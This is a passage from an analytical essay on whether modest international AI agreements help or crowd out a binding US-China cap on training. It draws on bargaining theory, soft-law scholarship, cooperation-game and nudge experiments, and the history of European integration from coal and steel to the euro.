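Agreements can also make a race look acceptable. If two governments sign a code for the responsible development of advanced AI, a company that follows it can tell legislators and investors that it is developing these systems in the approved way. Someone who thinks nobody should build them then has to argue against an international agreement as well as the company. This matters only if influential people would otherwise have objected and if they treat compliance as permission. Careful wording may reduce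 the risk, such as a clause stating that the code is not a judgment on whether further development is safe.

### Why states fight harder over lasting terms

Even if both governments want a cap, an earlier agreement could delay it. Fearon models two states that both prefer either of two deals to no deal but disagree about which is better. Each holds out, hoping the other will give in. Once one does, the model treats enforcement of the chosen deal as a repeated prisoner's dilemma.

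State 1 gets *x* per year from the deal it prefers and *y* from the other. State 2 gets 1 − *x* and 1 − *y*. While they hold out, they lose *c*₁ and *c*₂ per year, and both discount the future at an annual rate *r*. If they could enforce either deal and don't settle immediately, the expected delay in years is

(*x* − *y*) / (*r* × [1 + *c*₁ + *c*₂ − (*x* − *y*)]).

The delay grows as *r* falls, for two reasons. A state that cares more about later years puts a higher total value on the better deal, because that deal's advantage recurs every year. It also minds less about waiting another year for its deal.

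In the table, *x* is 1 and *y* is 0. In the middle column, each state loses 5 a year without a deal, so its preferred deal is worth 20% more to it than the other. In the right-hand column, each state loses 1 a year, so its preferred deal is worth twice as much to it as the other.

| Annual discount rate | Expected delay, preferred deal worth 20% more | Expected delay, preferred deal worth twice as much |
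|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.5 years | 2.5 years |
| 10% | 1 year | 5 years |
| 5% | 2 years | 10 years |
| 2% | 5 years | 25 years |

In Fearon's example, with a 10% discount rate and a 20% advantage, the states have a 63% chance of agreeing within a year.

Easy agreements could lengthen this bargaining in two ways. A respected joint institution might convince both governments that a cap would last, which amounts to lowering *r*. Halving *r* doubles the delay. An incident channel might also make the race less dangerous, reducing what each state loses while it waits. If that loss falls from 5 to 3 a year at a discount rate of 10%, the expected delay rises from 1 year to about 1.7. Each state's total loss is 5 either way, so the longer delay cancels the whole benefit of the channel.

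These figures describe the model's slowest equilibrium, and Fearon notes that others are faster. He also assumes that only two deals are possible. When states can propose any compromise, it is unclear in bargaining theory whether patience causes delay, and if both know exactly what the other wants, they usually agree at once. A cap can be set at many levels, which should speed agreement, though uncertainty about how much each side fears the race would slow it.

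Governments have less reason to hold out for better terms if the gains from a deal will soon disappear. They might therefore agree on a cap faster, but only if they believed the time for a useful one was running out. In the Kennedy Round of trade talks, negotiators made the key concessions just before the US president's negotiating authority expired in 1967. In the later Uruguay Round, the United States and the European Community let similar deadlines pass while each waited for the other to back down on farm subsidies.

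Fearon also identifies ways regimes help bargaining. Past deals give negotiators precedents to settle on, rules can determine who makes which offers and when, and a breakdown becomes more embarrassing when it threatens an established institution. It is therefore unclear from theory alone whether a standing AI forum would speed up or slow down talks on a cap.

### Soft law as a step or a rival

Legal scholars have a similar dispute about soft law. Shaffer and Pollack, following Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal, define hard law as binding, precise obligations that a third party has the power to interpret and implement. Law becomes softer as any of these three features weakens. Most of the AI agreements that supporters of easy-first sequencing want to start with would be soft in all three respects.

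Abbott and Snidal argued in 2000 that states sometimes design soft law as "a way station to harder legalization", though it is often preferable on its own terms. Soft law is easier to negotiate, intrudes less on sovereignty, and lets states learn before they commit. The routes to harder law that Abbott and Snidal describe include starting with a binding framework and adding detail over time, and starting with an agreement among a few states that others join later.

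Shaffer and Pollack accept that this happens, but they argue that states unhappy with existing law also often promote new texts to obscure or undermine it, and that these texts are typically soft law when the states lack the support or certainty needed for a new treaty. Their main example is the dispute between the United States and the European Union over genetically modified foods. Shaffer and Pollack (2011) found the same tactic in security affairs, where states and others used soft-law pronouncements on humanitarian intervention against long-standing rules on the use of force, making those rules less clear.

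The two accounts apply under different conditions, so they conflict less than they first appear to. Shaffer and Pollack expect soft and hard law to support each other when powerful states agree on a common approach, and to compete when those states disagree about who should gain and can choose among several overlapping regimes. AI governance between the United States and China looks more like the second situation. But Shaffer and Pollack mostly study soft law used against existing hard law, and the two countries have no binding limit on AI development that soft law could undermine. Their evidence bears more directly on whether a state could use a loose international code against stricter laws that others have already passed.

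They also find that linking a soft-law forum to binding rules elsewhere can lead states to bargain strategically and make the forum less able to build consensus by sharing information. Experts might likewise stop treating the definition of a "training run" as a technical question once a cap depended on it.

### Was the hard agreement ever available?

Supporters of early agreements reply that the hard agreement was never available. If neither government would have accepted a cap, a shared test standard can't have displaced one. Fearon offers some support for this, arguing that when states expect that they couldn't enforce any deal on an issue, they may sign something vague for political reasons, or a framework to structure later talks. In that case, the weak agreement results from the same obstacle that prevents a strong one.

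To tell whether an easy agreement crowded out a hard one, or the hard one would have failed anyway, a historian needs to know what both governments would have accepted just before the easy agreement. If the records show that each had authorised terms the other could accept, and that one later withdrew its offer because the easy agreement had removed its reason for making it, that is strong evidence of crowding out. If the two positions never overlapped and didn't change after the signing, the hard agreement probably failed for other reasons. Which records would settle the question depends on the mechanism of crowding out.

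| Mechanism | What the records would show |
|---|---|
| **Spent gains** | B had been ready to accept a cap as part of a package, but refused once it had the easy benefits |
| **Relieved pressure** | A government dropped its support for a cap because public or allied demands had faded |
| **Weak body** | Enough states supported a stronger agreement, but opponents used the existing body's mandate to block it |
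| **Low standard** | Governments wanted a stricter rule but rejected it because of the cost of replacing the first one |
| **Displaced activity** | Governments dropped plans for a wider limit because of investment in activities the first one had left free |
| **Approval of the race** | Legislators or officials who had favoured a cap cited compliance with the agreement as their reason for opposing it |

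Evidence that someone intended an easy agreement to block a limit doesn't show that it did. Dulles meant Open Skies to relieve pressure for arms control. But Matthew Evangelista, whose study of the 1950s talks Fearon discusses, concluded that most American officials preferred an unconstrained arms race to any agreement they could conceivably reach with Moscow. If so, there was no deal for the proposal to displace in 1955. Still, evidence of what those officials would have accepted in 1955 can't rule out that continued pressure might have changed their minds a few years later.

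Comparing countries that joined an easy agreement with similar countries that stayed out can help identify this longer-term effect. If support for a cap fell only in the countries that joined, the agreement would be a plausible cause, provided those countries weren't already losing interest. With AI, researchers could also record each government's stated position on limits before it signs an easy agreement and check it again a year or two later. Negotiating instructions would be much better evidence than public positions, but governments may keep those instructions secret for decades.

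## Controlled experiments on raising the stakes and on settling for small measures

Experiments with games test whether starting small helps by giving some groups low stakes at first and others high stakes. Survey experiments test whether hearing about a modest measure makes people less willing to support a demanding one.

### Raising the stakes when nobody gains by cheating

Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2020), in *One Step at a Time*, tested gradually raising the stakes in a coordination game. They recruited 256 people, mostly students, at Renmin University in Beijing and divided them into groups of four. In each round, every player received 20 points and contributed either that round's stake or nothing to a common pool. If all four contributed, each got back double the stake. If anyone held back, those who had contributed lost their stakes.

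At a stake of 14, a player therefore finished the round with 34 points if all four contributed, 20 if they held back, and 6 if they contributed but someone else didn't. Nobody could gain by holding back while the other three contributed, so the main reason to hold back was doubt that the others would contribute. A training cap would have the same structure if every government preferred joint restraint to racing alone.

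All the groups played for the high stake in rounds 7 to 12, but they reached it in different ways. The high stake was 14 in sixteen sessions and 12 in the other two. The table shows how often all four members paid.

| Stakes in rounds 1 to 6 | Groups | Success in round 7 | Success in round 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| High from the start | 18 | 17% | 17% |
| 2 throughout, then a jump | 18 | 33% | 33% |
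| 2, rising by 2 each round | 18 | 67% | 61% |

By the last round, 11 of the 18 gradual groups were succeeding, compared with 6 of the groups that had faced a jump and 3 of those that had started high. The gap between the gradual groups and those that started high is unlikely to be due to chance. The evidence that gradual increases beat a late jump is weaker, because a gap at least as large as the one observed between those groups would turn up about 6% of the time if the two schedules worked equally well. Ye and colleagues also gave ten groups extra money at the start and had them begin at the high stake. Only 30% of these succeeded in round 7, so the gradual groups did not do better simply because they had earned more by then.

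The gradual groups had a better start. In the first round, more than 90% of their players paid a stake of 2, while only about 60% of players who faced the high stake paid it. If four people decide independently, individual rates of 90% and 60% mean that all four will pay 66% and 13% of the time. A group that had failed in one round succeeded in the next less than 20% of the time, partly because players learned only that someone had held back, not how many had.

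The jump caused trouble for the same reason. When the stake rose suddenly from 2, the share of individuals who paid fell by 15 percentage points, but the share of groups that succeeded fell by about 40. Paying is worthwhile for a player who cares only about average earnings whenever the chance that the other three will pay is at least one half, whatever the stake. The players seem to have become less confident that the others would pay as the stake rose, and a small increase lowered that confidence less than a large one.

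Gradual growth in membership may help too. Ye and colleagues cite a 2006 experiment by Roberto Weber in which groups that added members slowly coordinated better than groups that started large. But slow change isn't always better. Ye and colleagues also cite a 2013 experiment by Offerman and van der Veen that tested whether subsidies for a public good could revive cooperation after it had failed. When the final subsidy was substantial, introducing it at once worked better than phasing it in.

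In the second half of their experiment, Ye and colleagues shuffled the players into new groups and kept the stake high. In the first round, 86% of players from the gradual groups paid, compared with 74% of everyone else. Their earlier success had made them more willing to cooperate with strangers, but the difference disappeared by the second round because many of their new partners had not paid.

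### Raising the stakes when cheating pays

Yoder and Haynes tested Kydd's theory of reassurance on 321 people at Purdue University, nearly all undergraduates. Each person played 24 to 43 two-round games, each with a randomly chosen partner. The computer gave each player either a trustworthy state's payoffs or an untrustworthy one's. Players knew their own type and the chance that their partner was trustworthy, which was one third, one half or two thirds.

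In the second round, a trustworthy player earned $1 if both cooperated and $0.67 by cheating a partner who cooperated. For an untrustworthy player, the two amounts were reversed. Either type earned $0.33 if neither cooperated and nothing if only the partner cheated. First-round payoffs were these amounts multiplied by a number between 0.2 and 2. Players saw their partner's first-round choice before making their second.

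The results followed the pattern Kydd predicted. When the first round was worth a fifth of the second, many untrustworthy players cooperated, and trustworthy players made fewer than 60% of the cooperative moves. When the first round was worth twice the second, trustworthy players made nearly 85% of the cooperative moves, but far fewer of them cooperated. Pairs of trustworthy players were most likely to cooperate in the second round when the first-round stakes were between these extremes.

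But they cooperated much less often than the model predicts. In 14 of the 18 combinations of trust and stakes, the model predicts that every pair of trustworthy players will cooperate in the second round. Averaged over the three levels of trust, the highest cooperation rate for these pairs was just over 40%, when the first round was worth 0.6 times as much as the second. At the highest level of trust, the best rate was 54%. At the lowest, trustworthy pairs failed to cooperate 60% to 80% of the time even at intermediate stakes.

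Many players were too pessimistic. Trustworthy players refused to cooperate in the first round 43% of the time when cooperating would have earned them more on average. For example, with trust at two thirds and the first round worth 60% as much as the second, the expected payoff was $0.91 for cooperating and $0.65 for refusing. Players who refused also learned less from their partner's behavior. After a partner cooperated, their trust rose by 19 percentage points, compared with 25 for those who had cooperated themselves, and they guessed their partner's type correctly less often (65% of the time compared with 79%). Practice didn't change how people played.

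Yoder and Haynes compared first rounds of different sizes, but every pair played two rounds. Their results show what size of first step works best, but not whether a first step is better than none. *Building trust: The costs and benefits of gradualism* (Kartal, Müller and Tremewan, 2021) compared having a first step with having none, in experiments with 684 students in Vienna and Konstanz.

In their game, a sender decides how much to entrust to a receiver, who can return the trust or cheat. The sender could choose no, low, medium or high trust in the gradual version, but only no trust or high trust in the all-or-nothing version. After each round the pair had a 75% chance of playing another, so a match lasted four rounds on average.

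In the baseline version, the sender earned 24 points by refusing to trust. High trust earned the sender 56 points if the receiver returned it and nothing if the receiver cheated. Low trust earned 32 if returned and 20 if the receiver cheated. The receiver got 42 points for returning high trust but 80 for cheating. One receiver in eight was a computer that always returned trust. Kartal and colleagues chose the payoffs so that a human receiver who cared only about money would eventually cheat.

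They ran both versions under four sets of conditions. The first column of figures gives the share of human receivers who would have to be reliable for immediate high trust to be worthwhile. The other two columns give the share of the possible joint gain that pairs achieved, where zero means no trust and 100% means full cooperation throughout.

| Conditions | Reliable receivers needed | Gradual game | All-or-nothing game |
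|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 4% | 33% | 46% |
| Larger loss when cheated | 15% | 27% | 31% |
| Smaller gain from cooperation | 24% | 38% | 38% |
| Smaller gain, and three of the eight receivers always cheat | 42% | 13% | 1% |

Only the differences in the first and last rows are statistically significant. In the baseline, most senders would trust in full at once when they had no smaller option, so the option of starting small mainly led them to trust less. In the last row, trusting in full at once was so dangerous that most senders wouldn't do it. In 61% of the all-or-nothing matches that lasted at least two rounds, the sender trusted in neither of the first two. When smaller steps were available, this happened in 22% of such matches.

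The joint gain in the first row includes what receivers made by cheating, which matters to a government that fears exploitation. Receivers took most of the extra gain in the all-or-nothing game. Senders, who take the risk, did not earn significantly more in either version of the baseline, so starting small did not significantly hurt them. In the last row, where trust was low, the option of starting small left senders clearly better off. Washington and Beijing probably have more in common with the pairs in that row than with those in the baseline, though nobody can calculate the equivalent of the 42% for them.

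Starting small may also change how the other side behaves. Receivers tended to return high trust less often in the gradual game than in the all-or-nothing game. Kartal and colleagues suggest that receivers who are tested often may infer that others expect them to cheat, which makes them less willing to cooperate. They also suggest that testing may make people think harder about what they could gain by cheating. The learning models don't include either effect.

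In these experiments, the researchers decided how large the steps would be. Andreoni, Kuhn and Samuelson, in *Building rational cooperation on their own*, let some players decide. Players at the University of Wisconsin–Madison played a prisoner's dilemma twice with the same partner, then changed partners. In each round, a player could take some tokens or give the partner three times as many. The amounts a player could take in the two rounds added up to 10 tokens, for example 4 in the first and 6 in the second. In five sessions of 22 people, the computer set this split at random. In three more sessions, both players proposed a split and the computer picked one of the proposals.

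Pairs earned most when they kept about two thirds of the stakes for the second round, whether the players or the computer had set the split. Players gradually learned this. In the 20-game sessions, 36% favoured starting small during the first six games and 54% during the last six. In a 40-game session, the share rose from 45% to 64%. Over the last ten games of the 20-game sessions, pairs earned about 10% more when players had set the stakes than when the computer had. The difference was 19% among pairs with between 40% and 60% of the stakes in the second round.

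Part of that advantage may exist because cooperative people prefer balanced splits, so we can't conclude that choosing the stakes caused all of it. But players also seemed to learn from their partners' proposals. Over the last ten games, they were more likely to cooperate when they could tell that their partner had also proposed a balanced split, although this pattern didn't appear over all 20 games. A government might likewise learn something from the first step a rival proposes, before either side acts.

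The gains were modest. Two players who never cooperated would together earn 20 tokens, and two who always cooperated would earn 60. In the last ten games, pairs averaged about 24 tokens when the computer set the stakes and 27 when the players did, so even the better arrangement achieved only about a sixth of the possible gain. The sessions with random stakes came from an earlier experiment by Andreoni and Samuelson, and Ye and colleagues point out that cooperation in those sessions was low when the stakes were high. Total earnings can therefore be a misleading guide for AI agreements, because they can rise when people cooperate in the small round, while easy-first sequencing is meant to produce cooperation in the large one.

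In both two-round experiments, the most successful first step was large, worth roughly half as much as the second step in Andreoni and colleagues' experiment and 0.6 times as much in Yoder and Haynes's. If anything similar holds between states, an agreement on terminology is far too small to be the first of two steps towards a training cap. It could be the first of many, but each further step takes time.

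### Whether a small measure weakens support for a larger one

None of these games includes voters, so they can't show whether an easy agreement reduces public pressure for a hard one. The best evidence on that comes from climate policy. In *The Hidden Cost of Nudging*, Hagmann, Ho and Loewenstein (2019) ran six studies to test for this kind of crowding out. They recall that before that, the economist Richard Thaler had noticed that the only source anyone cited for it was an opinion article Loewenstein had co-written.

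Their small measure was a nudge, a policy that steers people's choices without restricting them. It would enrol households in a renewable energy plan unless they opted out. The large measure was a carbon tax, set at $40 a ton in the first study. In the first three studies, some respondents could choose only between the tax and doing nothing, while others could choose the tax, the nudge, both or neither. The last three mainly compared people who considered the tax first with people who considered the nudge first. The table shows the share who supported the tax, with or without the nudge.

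| Test | Respondents | Tax alone or first | Nudge available or first |
|---|---|---|---|
| First study | 201 | 70% | 55% |
| Repeat of the first study | 401 | 72% | 63% |
| Same, with the cost of the tax stressed | 399 | 46% | 38% |
| Cost stressed, green energy nudge | about 400 | 45% | 26% |
| Cost stressed, pension nudge | about 400 | 44% | 44% |
| Order of the two decisions | 409 | 61% | 43% |
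| Same, graduates of a public policy school | 321 | 76% | 59% |
| Order of the two decisions, repeated | 379 | 70% | 60% |

The energy nudge reduced support for the tax by between 8 and 19 percentage points. Chance could plausibly explain three of the drops (the second, third and last rows), but the studies taken together leave little doubt that the nudge lowered support. The average effect was 0.30 standard deviations, which researchers usually count as small to moderate.

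Hagmann and colleagues found that a nudge towards saving for a pension had no effect on support for the carbon tax, but when it came before a larger social security tax, support for that tax fell from 59% to 41%. The small measure reduced support only when it addressed the same problem as the large one, so people weren't simply reluctant to adopt two policies at once. By this logic, an incident channel could weaken support for a training cap, but an agreement on trade or fisheries would not.

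Respondents who considered the tax first, however, supported the energy nudge just as often as those who considered the nudge first. This suggests that if governments put a cap to the public before the easier measures, they would reduce support for those measures only slightly, while the reverse order might reduce support for the cap. But the respondents made both decisions within minutes, and in diplomacy the two proposals might come years apart.

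Two pieces of information removed the effect. In the final study, 60% supported the tax when the nudge came first. Support rose to 72% when respondents also learned how little the nudge would reduce emissions, and to 73% when they learned that the revenue could pay for cuts in other taxes. Both figures are slightly above the 70% support when the tax came first. Support for the nudge stayed at around 80% throughout.

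Governments could easily copy the first of these remedies. When announcing an incident channel, a government could add that the channel does nothing to slow the development of more capable AI. It might not want to, because ministers who have just signed an agreement usually want credit for solving a problem.

All the choices in these studies were hypothetical, and the small measure had not yet come into force. Seth Werfel's 2017 study, *Household behaviour crowds out support for climate change policy when sufficient progress is perceived*, instead examined steps people had already taken. He asked randomly chosen respondents in Japan to report what they had done to save energy after the Fukushima nuclear accident. This reminder of past progress made them less likely to support a higher tax on carbon emissions, even though nobody had offered them a new policy. The effect was larger among people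 who had done more.

In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (2019), Neil Malhotra, Benoît Monin and Michael Tomz report experiments with voters, environmental activists and government officials. In all three groups, modest voluntary programmes by companies reduced demand for stricter government rules, most strongly when every company in the industry took part. Supporters of voluntary AI codes want every leading developer to sign, but a code with full participation may also reduce demand for binding rules the most.

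Crowding out doesn't always happen, however. Alexander Maki and colleagues (2019) combined studies of whether getting people to do one environmentally friendly thing affects what they do next. The average effects were small. People became slightly more inclined to say they would do something else, but they didn't do more. The nudge studies instead measured support for a costly policy when a cheaper one was on offer, which is closer to the choice between an easy AI agreement and a cap.

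All of these studies concern the environment or pensions, and voters may think differently about AI. Researchers could easily run an equivalent test by telling a random half of participants about a new incident channel, then asking all of them whether they support a training cap. They could then repeat the test, also explaining that the channel does not restrict training.

### What students and survey respondents can show about governments

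Yoder and Haynes used students as subjects, and they argue that if officials reason more carefully than undergraduates, officials should follow Kydd's model more closely. The students responded to stakes as the model predicts, so officials probably would too. But the low rates of cooperation might partly reflect students' mistakes, in which case governments could cooperate more often. Yoder and Haynes also cite a 2006 study by Mintz, Redd and Vedlitz, which found that students and military officers differ significantly in their choices and in how they respond to uncertainty.

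Officials might also do worse than these players, who had little at stake. Those in Beijing earned about $3 each, and those in Vienna and Konstanz about €33. A player who lost to a cheat in one game started the next with a new partner and no lasting damage. A government that kept to a cap while its rival secretly trained a more capable model might not be able to recover. That risk could make even a government that reasoned perfectly more cautious than the pessimistic students at Purdue.

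The players also had much better information than governments would. They knew the payoffs, and in games with a temptation to cheat, they saw what their partner had done. Yoder and Haynes also told their players the probability that the partner was trustworthy. Early steps build trust only if breaches are detected, so experiments with perfect detection probably overstate how much an early AI agreement would achieve.

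The gap between respondents and decision-makers looks narrower for crowding out. Hagmann and colleagues surveyed policy-school graduates, 54% of whom held or had held a position in which they influenced public policy. Support for the carbon tax fell by 17 points among all the graduates and by 18 in the general sample, so expertise doesn't appear to have reduced the effect much. Hagmann and colleagues also found crowding out when they looked only at graduates with policy experience. But the graduates were giving personal opinions, while a minister has advisers, months to deliberate and organised interests to satisfy. A survey can't show whether a 17-point fall in support would change what a government does.

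### Changing the issue as well as the stakes

Most of the games raise the stakes within a single task. When the stake in Beijing rose from 2 to 4, players still faced the same decision, so their experience of the last round was directly relevant to the next. A move from shared terminology to a training cap changes the task, and different officials may handle the two. The successful gradual groups in Beijing are therefore better evidence about a cap that starts small and tightens than about a sequence that begins with shared terminology.

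An older experiment more closely resembles the AI sequence. In *Increasing Cooperation in Prisoner's Dilemmas by Establishing a Precedent of Efficiency in Coordination Games* (2000), Marc Knez and Colin Camerer had groups play a coordination game and then a prisoner's dilemma. Groups that had coordinated well cooperated more in the dilemma, even though the first game had given nobody a reason to cheat. This is evidence against the learning models' strict conclusion that such a game reveals nothing useful about a partner. But the effect depended on how similar the two games looked to the players, for example whether the choices had the same labels.

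If the same is true of governments, an early agreement would help a later cap more if it involved similar work. For example, two governments could treat a cap as an extension of what they already do if the officials who would monitor it were already exchanging figures on the computing power used in large training runs. They would have much less to build on if they had agreed only on what to call a frontier model.

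## European integration: from coal and steel to the limits of common defence

Supporters of easy-first sequencing often point to Europe. Six states, several of them enemies until 1945, pooled their coal and steel in the early 1950s, and by 1999 they shared a currency with five others. According to *Neofunctionalism* (Niemann and Schmitter, 2009), Haas's theory of spillover was at its height until the mid-1960s, while events seemed to support it. Later events fit the theory less well, and even the early successes have other possible causes.

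### Coal and steel as a first step

On 9 May 1950 Robert Schuman, the French foreign minister, proposed putting all French and West German coal and steel production under a common High Authority. Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg joined the talks, and in April 1951 the six countries signed the treaty creating the European Coal and Steel Community.

The text of Schuman's proposal, in the European Union's *Schuman Declaration May 1950*, suggests that the coal and steel plan addressed security and set binding commitments from the start, although many accounts treat it as a safe, technical first step. Schuman described the coal and steel regions as long devoted to making "munitions of war", and he argued that pooling their output would make war between France and Germany materially impossible. The High Authority's decisions would bind member governments, subject to appeal. Members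 would immediately stop charging customs duties on each other's coal and steel.

This was a collaboration game, because any of the six could gain by subsidising its own mills or charging foreigners more for coal while the others kept to the rules. The Community therefore needed an authority and a court. Schuman called his plan "one limited but decisive point", which is close to the approach that Kydd's and Watson's models support, starting with a small piece of the hard problem. The nearest AI counterpart would be joint control of advanced chips or large data centres rather than a shared glossary.

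The six could attempt something this hard partly because of their circumstances. Allied troops still occupied West Germany, and an International Ruhr Authority already controlled how much of the region's coal and steel went to export. Schuman's plan left the Authority's powers alone for as long as they remained in force. Two weeks later, Jean Monnet, the French planner behind the proposal, explained it to the Allied High Commission, which supervised West Germany for the occupying powers. *The Schuman Declaration*, in CVCE's Luxembourg research archive, includes his address. West Germany therefore had little freedom to lose by exchanging controls imposed by others for controls in which it had a say.

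France was also taking less of a risk than it seemed, because it had belonged to NATO, the US-led alliance, since 1949. If West Germany had broken the agreement and rearmed, France would not have faced it alone. American protection therefore probably reduced how much France needed to trust West Germany before cooperating.

Ruggie, Katzenstein and colleagues (2005), in *Transformations in World Politics*, add that Monnet had the support of the American government. They describe coal and steel as his second choice after more direct routes, such as military unification, had failed, although the best-known attempt at military unification came later. They also note that both industries were in decline, so joint management could help governments with the cost of adjusting. The American and Chinese governments don't have this reason to manage AI jointly, because their AI industries are not in decline.

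### The army France proposed and then rejected

The Korean War began in June 1950 and made West German rearmament more urgent. That October the French prime minister, René Pleven, proposed a European army that would include German troops. The six signed a treaty for a European Defence Community in May 1952. Four had approved it by the time it reached the French National Assembly, and Italy was waiting for the French result.

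On 30 August 1954 the Assembly voted 319 to 264 for a procedural motion that cut off debate and defeated the treaty. Time's *France the Assassination* reported that the prime minister, Pierre Mendès France, abstained with his cabinet, and that neither Pleven nor Schuman got to speak. Edouard Herriot, a veteran deputy, told the Assembly that the Defence Community "would mean the end of France", according to a news report in Papers Past's *Final Vote*.

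The historian Emmanuel Mourlon-Druol gives three reasons for the rejection:

- The danger seemed to have passed. Stalin died in March 1953 and the fighting in Korea stopped that July.
- French opinion was strongly against a European army, and the 1951 election had strengthened the Gaullists and Communists, who opposed it.
- The treaty had changed. Pleven's original plan discriminated against West Germany, but German negotiators had removed those clauses, and the French parliament disliked the result.

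CVCE's *The refusal to ratify the EDC Treaty* adds that heavy American pressure to ratify irritated French deputies. Mendès France asked the other five governments to make the army less supranational, and they refused.

The defence treaty's defeat in 1954 is weaker evidence than the seven decades since about what a long period of economic cooperation can do for defence, because cooperation on coal and steel had hardly had a chance to help by then. Pleven made his proposal five months after Schuman's, before the coal and steel treaty existed, and the High Authority started work only in August 1952, after the six had signed the defence treaty. The vote was also close. If 28 deputies had switched sides, the motion would have failed and the debate would have continued, though the treaty might still have lost.

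The six states agreed on the army when they were afraid, but by the time they voted on it, nearly four years after Pleven's proposal, their fear had eased. If a government proposes an AI cap after a serious accident and ratification takes several years, fear could ease in the same way before the vote.

After the treaty's rejection, West Germany rearmed through NATO and Western European Union, a looser body that its members set up that October and that CVCE calls a feeble substitute. Mourlon-Druol notes the irony that West Germany gained far more this way than it would have under the treaty. The new arrangement removed the main practical reason for a European army, so it may have prevented a second attempt to create one.

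### The common market and national bargains

The failure did not put governments off easier agreements, as the nudge studies would suggest. Nine months later, the foreign ministers of the six met in Messina to plan new joint projects. In March 1957 they signed two treaties in Rome, creating the European Economic Community (EEC), a common market, and Euratom, for atomic energy.

The coal and steel community supplied people and institutions for the EEC and Euratom. Pierre Uri, who had helped draft the 1951 treaty, wrote much of the report that led to the new treaties, and all three communities came to share a court and an assembly. But cooperation did not expand quite as functional spillover would predict. Monnet had placed more hope in atomic energy, the next energy sector after coal, than in the common market, yet the common market grew while Euratom stayed fairly minor. The governments also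 kept tighter control as they extended cooperation to many more subjects, giving the EEC's Commission less power to decide for itself than the High Authority had.

In *The Choice for Europe* (1998), Moravcsik instead explains the main treaties from 1957 to 1992 as bargains between national leaders, who mostly wanted what powerful economic groups at home wanted. He argues that the states that needed a deal least got the best terms, and that governments gave powers to common institutions to make their promises credible. On this view, the EEC was created because German manufacturers wanted export markets and French farmers wanted customers, and it might well have been created without the coal and steel pool.

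This account explains the terms of the treaties, including the limits on the Commission, better than Haas does, but it explains less well what happened between treaties. In 1963, for example, the European Court of Justice ruled that people and companies could rely on EEC law directly in national courts, which no government had clearly agreed to in 1957. Companies then invested on the assumption that the market would stay open, which gave them more reason to want it widened.

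The two accounts are therefore easier to combine than the dispute between them suggests. Governments may have made every major decision, as Moravcsik holds, while earlier agreements changed what their voters and companies asked for. An AI agreement could work the same way, but only if it changed the interests of people with influence over a cap, and a forum where officials compare definitions probably wouldn't do that.

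### Hoffmann's objection and Haas's retreat

In 1965 the Commission proposed changes that would have increased its own powers. French president Charles de Gaulle responded by withdrawing his ministers from EEC meetings for about six months. They returned after a compromise that in practice let a government block a majority vote when it believed a very important interest was at stake.

In *Obstinate or Obsolete*, Hoffmann (1966) used the crisis to argue that spillover has a limit. He agreed that it could work on economic welfare, where a government can accept a loss on one issue because it expects gains on others. But on a vital issue, he argued, gains elsewhere don't make up for a loss, and governments prefer to rely on themselves. If he was right, linkage is less useful than the package deal described earlier implies, because a government that sees a training cap as a threat to its survival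 won't accept one in return for gains on test recognition.

Hoffmann also argued that the purpose of integration was ambiguous. Some supporters wanted a new superpower, and others wanted to end power politics. They could cut tariffs together without settling this, but to agree on a foreign policy or an army they had to decide what it was for. In his account, success on easy subjects brings governments to the hard ones sooner, with the question of purpose still open. AI agreements could face the same problem. One government might support common tests because it hopes they will lead to a cap, and another because it hopes they will make a cap unnecessary. The two could cooperate on tests but would disagree once someone proposed the cap.

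Hoffmann also thought that nuclear deterrence had removed the strongest reason for merging armies, because European states no longer expected to be conquered. American protection may therefore have helped the integration of coal and steel by making it safe to attempt, but hindered common defence by making it less necessary.

Later events have supported his article's argument about defence, but not its claim that there was no stable middle ground between cooperation among nations and the creation of a new nation. He wrote that halfway arrangements would therefore have to either grow or collapse, but the European Union (EU) has now occupied that middle ground for decades.

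Haas twice declared his theory obsolescent in the 1970s, and Ruggie and colleagues attribute his loss of faith mainly to de Gaulle. In *Turbulent fields and the theory of regional integration*, Haas (1976) identified three assumptions in theories of integration that no longer matched how governments behaved: that the process would end in a recognisable set of institutions, that members would put their partners ahead of outsiders when the two conflicted, and that decisions would come in small, loosely connected steps. Governments had instead begun to connect issues in a new way, which Haas called "fragmented issue linkage", to avoid piecemeal answers to industrial change.

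### The single market and the euro

Integration sped up again in 1986, when the members, by now twelve, signed the Single European Act. It set a deadline of 1992 for removing the remaining barriers to trade and allowed majority votes on most of the necessary laws. Earlier agreements had helped. A 1979 court ruling had established that a product lawfully sold in one member state could generally be sold in the others, and the Commission drew up the list of roughly 300 measures for removing the barriers. Large companies had also organised across borders to demand a single market, as Haas had expected.

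But the main governments wanted it too. The British government favoured free markets, and the French government had turned away from a more protected economy in 1983 after a series of currency crises. Moravcsik's account explains why the breakthrough came in 1986 and not ten years earlier, when the same court and Commission already existed, while Haas's explains why governments had a plan ready to adopt.

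The euro is the best evidence that cooperation can reach a core power of the state. Ruggie and colleagues note that governments had rejected a common currency several times because it intruded too far on sovereignty. They agreed to it at Maastricht in December 1991, 41 years after Schuman's proposal. The single market contributed directly by letting money move freely across borders, which made it hard for governments to keep their exchange rates steady while each ran its own monetary policy. Sharing a currency was one solution.

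German reunification in 1990 is the main rival explanation. It made France and others keener to tie Germany to its neighbours. Ruggie and colleagues accept this but argue that it supports Haas, because governments answered a security worry with more integration, which was possible only because they had already integrated so much. That is plausible. It also means that the earlier agreements needed a shock before they produced the harder one, and AI negotiators can't schedule a shock. (Ruggie and colleagues were Haas's former students, coauthors or friends, and they wrote before the euro crisis that began in 2009.)

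They say Haas was "wrong about being wrong", a phrase they take from Emanuel Adler. Haas himself only partly returned to his theory. In an introduction to a new edition of *The Uniting of Europe*, which he finished weeks before his death in 2003, he tried to work out how the theory should change. The theory doesn't specify how long spillover takes, which matters particularly for AI. Supporters can therefore treat a decade of stagnation as a pause, but they can't use the theory to promise a cap by any given date.

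### When voters pay attention

The officials and lobbyists in Haas's account worked best when the public paid little attention. Liesbet Hooghe and Gary Marks argue in *A Postfunctionalist Theory of European Integration* (2008) that this period of inattention has ended. Voters once left Europe to their leaders, an attitude Hooghe and Marks call a "permissive consensus". As integration began to affect borders, money and national identity, parties started to compete over it, and leaders had to bargain within limits set by public disagreement, or a "constraining dissensus".

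This explains several events better than Haas's and Moravcsik's theories do. French and Dutch voters rejected a European constitution in 2005, and British voters chose to leave the EU in 2016 although most large companies wanted to stay. During the euro crisis, governments created a joint rescue fund and common bank supervision, as a theory of spillover would predict, but fear of hostile voters slowed them. Hooghe and Marks suggested in 2019 that scholars use the rival theories together, since each focuses on different actors.

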